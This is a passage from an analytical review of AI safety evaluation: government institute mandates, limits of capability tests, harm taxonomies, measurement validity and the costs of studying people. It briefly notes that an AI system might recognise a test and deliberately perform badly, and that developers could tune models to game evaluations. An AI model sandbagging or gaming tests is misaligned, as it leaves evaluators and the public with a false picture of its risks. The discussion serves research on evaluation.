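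Part of Ball's argument was political. The Biden administration had used "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, which Ball thought made the subject divisive and effective policy impossible. Many people in Washington wrongly believed that the institute was trying to give AI systems progressive opinions. This is a serious argument against a wider mandate for someone who cares most about catastrophic risks, because wider work could lose the institute the political support that its narrower work depends on. The argument is weaker in countries where bias and misinformation are less partisan.

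Still, Ball wanted the institute to broaden its work eventually. A hospital buying an AI system to update patient records needs to know whether it does that job reliably, which general tests in mathematics or science do not measure. Ball proposed that the institute publish tools and guidelines, and perhaps fund some new tests, so that other organisations could develop evaluations for particular industries. This resembles the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for tests of particular applications, but Ball's proposal is mainly meant to help businesses adopt AI with confidence. A test that simulated a task without nurses or patients would also still be a capability evaluation.

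### How far capability tests can be trusted

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that, even for catastrophic risks, a successful capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a computer can do at least that, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

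Their example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several, so the first result was far below the limit of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think testing could in principle assess the risk of people misusing existing models. Testers would only have to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. They may have an advantage if they can use versions without safeguards and attackers cannot. They would lose that advantage if the developer published the model or someone stole it, and even with it they might not match the resources of a hostile state.

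Forecasting is harder, because it assumes that a warning sign will appear well before the dangerous ability does, and the two might emerge together. Risks from AI systems acting on their own are the hardest to test for, since a system might recognise a test and deliberately perform badly.

None of this makes wider testing the remedy. A study in which novices fail to do dangerous laboratory work with a chatbot also sets only a lower bound on what people could do with AI, because others may succeed with more practice or a better tool. Barnett and Thiergart see a use for evaluations in preparing society, for instance by giving early warning of which jobs AI might automate, but their main conclusion is that governments and companies should not rely on evaluations as the chief means of keeping AI safe. That is a problem for both sides of the debate. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged the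 limits of its testing, writing that it has a long way to go before it could claim to find the most that a determined attacker could achieve.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about the institutes' mandate. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a system that can assure the public that products are safe, and capability tests are clearly insufficient for that. The UK institute, however, set out to give early warning of severe risks. Someone could accept the whole argument about context and still think that an institute with that aim should spend most of its money on capability tests.

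A wider mandate would also achieve little without data on how people use AI. Developers can let an institute test a model before release without telling it who uses their products, for what, or with what results. Legal powers to obtain this information would help more than a wider mandate. Omaar's incident reports are a partial substitute and need no new powers, but they would miss harms that nobody notices.

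Each side is right about when to test for different harms. Before release, an institute has to check whether a model can help with biological weapons, but a change in public trust happens only after many people have used a system. The UK institute already tests models after release too, but in its early work it said it did this to monitor their performance and set a baseline for later models. Those tests measure capabilities again, not effects on society.

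Developers know their models best but also have the strongest interest in a good result, which is a reason for government to repeat some of their capability tests. Sector regulators know more about hospitals or banks than an AI institute does, so they are probably better placed to judge AI products used there, if they can get technical help.

A government might want both kinds of evidence. Suppose an AI institute turns off a new model's safeguards and finds that the model can take over a simulated, undefended company network without human help. The test shows a dangerous ability, but not how often an attack on a defended company would succeed.

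Suppose also that a national cyber security agency, which deals with attacks on real organisations, finds that most attackers use older, cheaper models and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

The first finding gives warning of attacks that may not have happened yet, but a government that had only this finding might worry most about the newest models. The second shows which defences work at present, though on its own it might lead a government to conclude that ordinary precautions were enough. An AI institute could not easily collect the second kind of evidence by itself, which is a reason to pair it with bodies that know a particular field, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for sector regulators. Such evidence is relatively easy to collect in cyber security, because a company that discovers a break-in has someone to report it to. It would be harder to collect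 on chatbots that gradually change people's opinions, because the people affected may never notice.

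## Objections to the framework and its practical limits

Both sides of the dispute over government institutes assumed that evaluators can list the harms an AI system might cause and then test for them. In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) doubt that this approach, which relies on lists called taxonomies of harm, works well for effects on society. Their short paper cites a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which six of the framework's thirteen authors (not including Bariach) helped to write, but not the 2023 paper. The objection therefore applies to the framework only indirectly, through the similar taxonomy in the 2023 paper.

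### Who decides what counts as harm

Researchers usually write a taxonomy of harms for a technology, such as image generators or AI agents. Berman and colleagues ask readers to imagine taxonomies for different social settings instead. They argue that organising harms by technology makes the technology look like the main cause and its developer look like the obvious party to address them. They also argue that it draws attention to harms that evaluators can detect by testing the model alone.

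They argue that a model's impacts, including harm, depend on how and where people use it, so predictions meant to hold everywhere are hard to make and check. They also argue that any taxonomy will be incomplete.

The second premise is that some impacts are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them. Developers of multilingual models often assume that everyone should have language technology in their first language. They look for languages in which a model performs badly, and one remedy is to collect more data in those languages. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about managing their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it on to later generations, and collecting more data could harm them. A taxonomy can list both poor performance and loss of control over data, but it cannot show how much of one would justify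 the other. Berman and colleagues think the community should lead that decision, partly because a developer may want something different.

The third premise is that choosing what to measure is an exercise of power. An evaluator's choices make some concerns look legitimate and leave others out, and these choices become harder to challenge once a test is standard. The paper compares this to cost-benefit analysis in environmental assessments, which puts a monetary value on nature.

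Berman and colleagues conclude that governance should come before prediction. Governments or affected communities would oversee how organisations use AI and deliberate about how to balance its competing effects. Taxonomies and evaluations would inform their decisions. Berman and colleagues leave open how to set up this governance.

Weidinger and colleagues had conceded much of this a year earlier. They wrote that evaluation is incomplete and "never value-neutral", since evaluators choose which harms to measure, how to measure them and what result is good enough. They also warned, in a point close to the language example, that a community may not want to take part in an evaluation if that means unpaid work or surveillance. They asked for monitoring after release, swift recourse for people who suffer harm, and companies that can delay, stop or suspend a system. They wanted a legitimate source,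 such as a democratic institution or a deliberation centred on the people affected, to set the threshold for "safe enough". That threshold could differ between uses, because a false statement matters more in a news service than in a creative writing tool.

The premise about context is therefore hardly an objection to the framework, which has its two outer layers because context matters. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* cites the two papers together as making similar arguments. Incommensurability is more of a problem. The 2023 paper suggests that combining several results into one score can make them easier to interpret, though it warns that this can hide faults in individual tests. But a combined score needs weights, and in the language example any choice of weights would favor one side.

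The objection that holds up best is that the 2023 framework keeps developers at the centre by leaving much of the evaluation to them. Ideally, affected people would take part in the important value judgements, but the framework does not specify who would organise this or what would happen if a company ignored the outcome. Without such arrangements, the company decides, as Google DeepMind did when it relied mainly on model outputs to test Gemini.

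Putting governance first still requires evaluation. A community deciding whether to share its language data would want to know how much the model would improve and whether it might leak private recordings. Monitoring is also a kind of measurement, so whoever governs would have to choose what to monitor, and would gain the power that Berman and colleagues worry about. And if a model could help someone make biological weapons, oversight that starts after release may come too late. The objection is a good reason to give outsiders a say in which tests matter and what follows from the results, but a much weaker reason to stop developers from testing.

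### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend separating the definition of a harm from the technical work of measuring it, as one way to give outsiders a say. Their argument, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, exposes a weakness in the framework, although they cite the 2023 paper in support, as a sign of growing awareness that generative AI is hard to measure.

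Social scientists have long measured concepts that people disagree about, such as democracy. In the approach that Wallach and colleagues adapt, researchers start with a broad idea and narrow it to an explicit definition before building an instrument, such as a questionnaire or a scoring rule, and collecting measurements. AI researchers often jump from the broad idea straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers but gave only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation counted as one.

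For text that demeans a social group, an explicit definition might list patterns such as comparing the group to an animal, an object or a disease. Members of the group can dispute that list without technical training. People with disabilities, for instance, might point out that it omits calling them "inspirational". Group members would find it much harder to dispute how a software classifier works.

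The 2023 paper has no separate step of this kind. It defines each harm in a sentence or so, then moves to operationalisation. It sensibly advises evaluators to consult experts and the literature, document the limits of a test, and compare different tests of the same concept. But suppose that a capability test counts false statements, a human interaction study measures changes in belief, and a systemic study measures trust in newspapers. If a system does well on the first and badly on the last, the reason may be context, as the framework would suggest. The three studies may also have measured different things, since trust in newspapers can fall because of the newspapers' own mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators need a shared definition of misinformation and an account of how each measure relates to it. Wallach and colleagues do not make this criticism of the framework, but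 it follows from their argument.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, goes further, arguing that benchmarks help create what they appear to measure. Johnson asked LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, several versions of a question about the importance of family. Small changes in wording, such as replacing "important" with "unimportant", produced divergent answers. An evaluator who used only one version might have reported a firm finding about the model's values that was largely a result of the wording.

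Johnson instead proposes asking the model each question in several ways, estimating the probability it assigns to each answer, and comparing the resulting distribution with people's answers in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Under the 2023 framework, this is still capability evaluation, because the survey is used as a comparison and nobody uses the system. The thesis also proposes studying feedback loops between machines, people and societies. This resembles the framework's three layers, and the 2023 paper also mentions such feedback, but Johnson makes it central.

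The underlying disagreement is about what an evaluation is for. Johnson wants it to describe the values a system expresses, without judging what they ought to be. That is useful for showing whose values a test favours, but a safety evaluation must also judge whether the risk is acceptable, because whoever decides whether to release the system needs that judgement.

Johnson's bibliography includes a 2021 paper by Weidinger and others on harms from language models but omits the 2023 paper, so the thesis is not a direct response to it either. It is unclear whether anyone has published a sustained critique of the 2023 paper itself. The related criticism is also not fully independent of Google, because Ben Hutchinson of Google Research co-wrote the paper on taxonomies and hosted Johnson during a year-long internship there.

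### Effects that appear late

Even a well-defined harm may not be measurable in time to prevent it. Many systemic impacts appear only after large numbers of people have adopted a system, when change is hard, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Weidinger and colleagues think the dilemma may be milder for software, because a company can update it after release, at some cost. That is true of a chatbot on the company's own servers, but much less so of a model that anyone can download. Updates also cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as the loss of jobs or the closure of a local newspaper.

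"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" proposes repeated evaluation, starting before release, but acknowledges that the early methods have weaknesses. Comparing a model's abilities with the tasks in a job does not show whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job. A pilot study in one business observes real use, but wide adoption may cancel the effect. For example, a translation agency that doubles its speed with AI may win customers from its rivals only until they do the same. A pilot also exposes some people to a system before anyone knows how safe it is.

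Missing data is another difficulty, as the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* illustrates. The paper tested its framework on Australia, using public information about the country's readiness for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, but had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Many of its sources were international rankings, which can show that Australia is better prepared than another country but not that it is well prepared. There was a useful index for health emergencies but no comparable one for cyber security. To measure the supply of cyber security professionals, the paper suggests counting the people in a country who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a loose proxy because most programmers are not security specialists. The exercise still pointed to some practical improvements, such as better stockpiles for health emergencies.

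### Effects that are hard to detect

Some harms are so slight for each user that an ordinary experiment will miss them. Suppose 10% of people who use an ordinary search engine come away with a false belief, and a chatbot raises this share. The table shows roughly how many people an experiment would need in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

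| Share misled by the chatbot (invented figures) | People needed in each group | Extra people misled among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| 15% | 700 | 500,000 |
| 11% | 14,700 | 100,000 |

The smallest effect in the table would still mislead 100,000 more people, but detecting it would take an experiment with more than 29,000 participants.

A company that monitors millions of users can find small differences but has trouble identifying the cause. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that chatbots make people lonely. The company could test this by randomly giving some users a different version of the chatbot, but that raises an ethical problem. According to the 2023 paper, tests on users often receive less ethical scrutiny than psychology experiments, and some have harmed users' well-being.

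### The cost of studying people

Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study illustrates what human interaction evaluation requires in practice. Its nine experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, covered one type of harm in single conversations with one model, and that model's successor was released before the results were published.

Other harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may develop only over repeated use, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that behavioural experiments may expose participants to harm and often draw them from rich, educated, industrialised populations. AI companies may lack staff who can design such experiments and review their ethics.

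The 2023 paper describes the general problem as a "realism trade-off" between the resources an evaluation requires and the accuracy of its results. A researcher who spends months observing one hospital can learn in detail how its staff use a system, but the findings may not apply to the next hospital. An automated benchmark takes few enough resources to run on every new version of a model, but it misses most of what happens in either hospital. Laboratory experiments involve a similar compromise, because the controls that help researchers identify a cause also make the situation less like real life.

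"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" recommends combining methods. A developer could run cheap tests often and repeat a human study only when those tests show a worrying change. This requires a cheap test that predicts effects on people. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, counting manipulative techniques did not predict those effects. Until such tests exist, developers will have to choose between repeating expensive studies and relying on results from older models.

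The cost of applying the framework is a stronger objection for a university than for a large AI company. Large companies already employ people to test products on users, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that these teams could extend their work to safety. This would make releases more expensive, but the companies would not have to start from scratch.

### Systems without a fixed setting

Evaluation requires many more participants when a system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, has no single setting. Covering ten uses, five groups of users and four languages would mean testing 200 combinations. With 1,000 participants for each, evaluating one version of one model would require 200,000 people.

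Nobody will evaluate every possible use, so evaluators have to choose. Weidinger and colleagues suggest imagining particular applications and mapping "critical user journeys", the steps someone might take to get something done. Evaluators would start with high-risk uses and later check their assumptions by monitoring what people do. This is a workable way to set priorities, but it can miss a use that nobody imagined. It also gives more influence to whoever imagines the applications, which brings back the objection about power.

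*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety response to the *International AI Safety Report*, draws a more radical conclusion. It calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because more general systems operate in more complex settings with more sources of hazard. For many safety-critical uses, it recommends simpler systems that engineers can analyse and constrain. This recommendation is closer to Leveson's approach than the 2023 framework is, because it controls hazards by changing the design rather than only adding more evaluation.

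The recommendation makes sense for a chemical plant or a hospital ward, where a manager can choose which system to install. It is less useful when someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain. No organisation chose that use, and having a safer specialised system available does not prevent it, so someone still has to find out how people respond to the chatbot's answers.

### Tests that become targets

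Frequent use can make a good test less reliable. The 2023 framework separates development tests from assurance evaluations because of Goodhart's law, but the separation is hard to maintain. According to the paper, developers sometimes use a test meant for release decisions to guide improvements to the model. A model may also have unintentionally learned the answers from its training data. The framework therefore recommends keeping assurance tests secret, making sure developers cannot reconstruct them, and updating them over time.

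Companies can also train models to do well on tests with human participants, though this is harder. If a company knows that evaluators count how many people believe a chatbot's false answers, it can make the chatbot sound doubtful about everything. Fewer people will then believe its answers, whether true or false, so evaluators would have to measure belief in both.

Secrecy also conflicts with the framework's other aims. The framework calls for standardised tests so that people can compare systems, but changing the questions makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. It also calls for the public to help decide what to evaluate, which is difficult if they cannot see the test. Wallach and colleagues' distinction between a definition and an instrument offers a partial solution. An independent evaluator could publish its definition of a harm for anyone to dispute and keep only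 the test questions secret. Outsiders would still have to trust that the questions matched the definition, at least until the evaluator retired the questions and could publish them.
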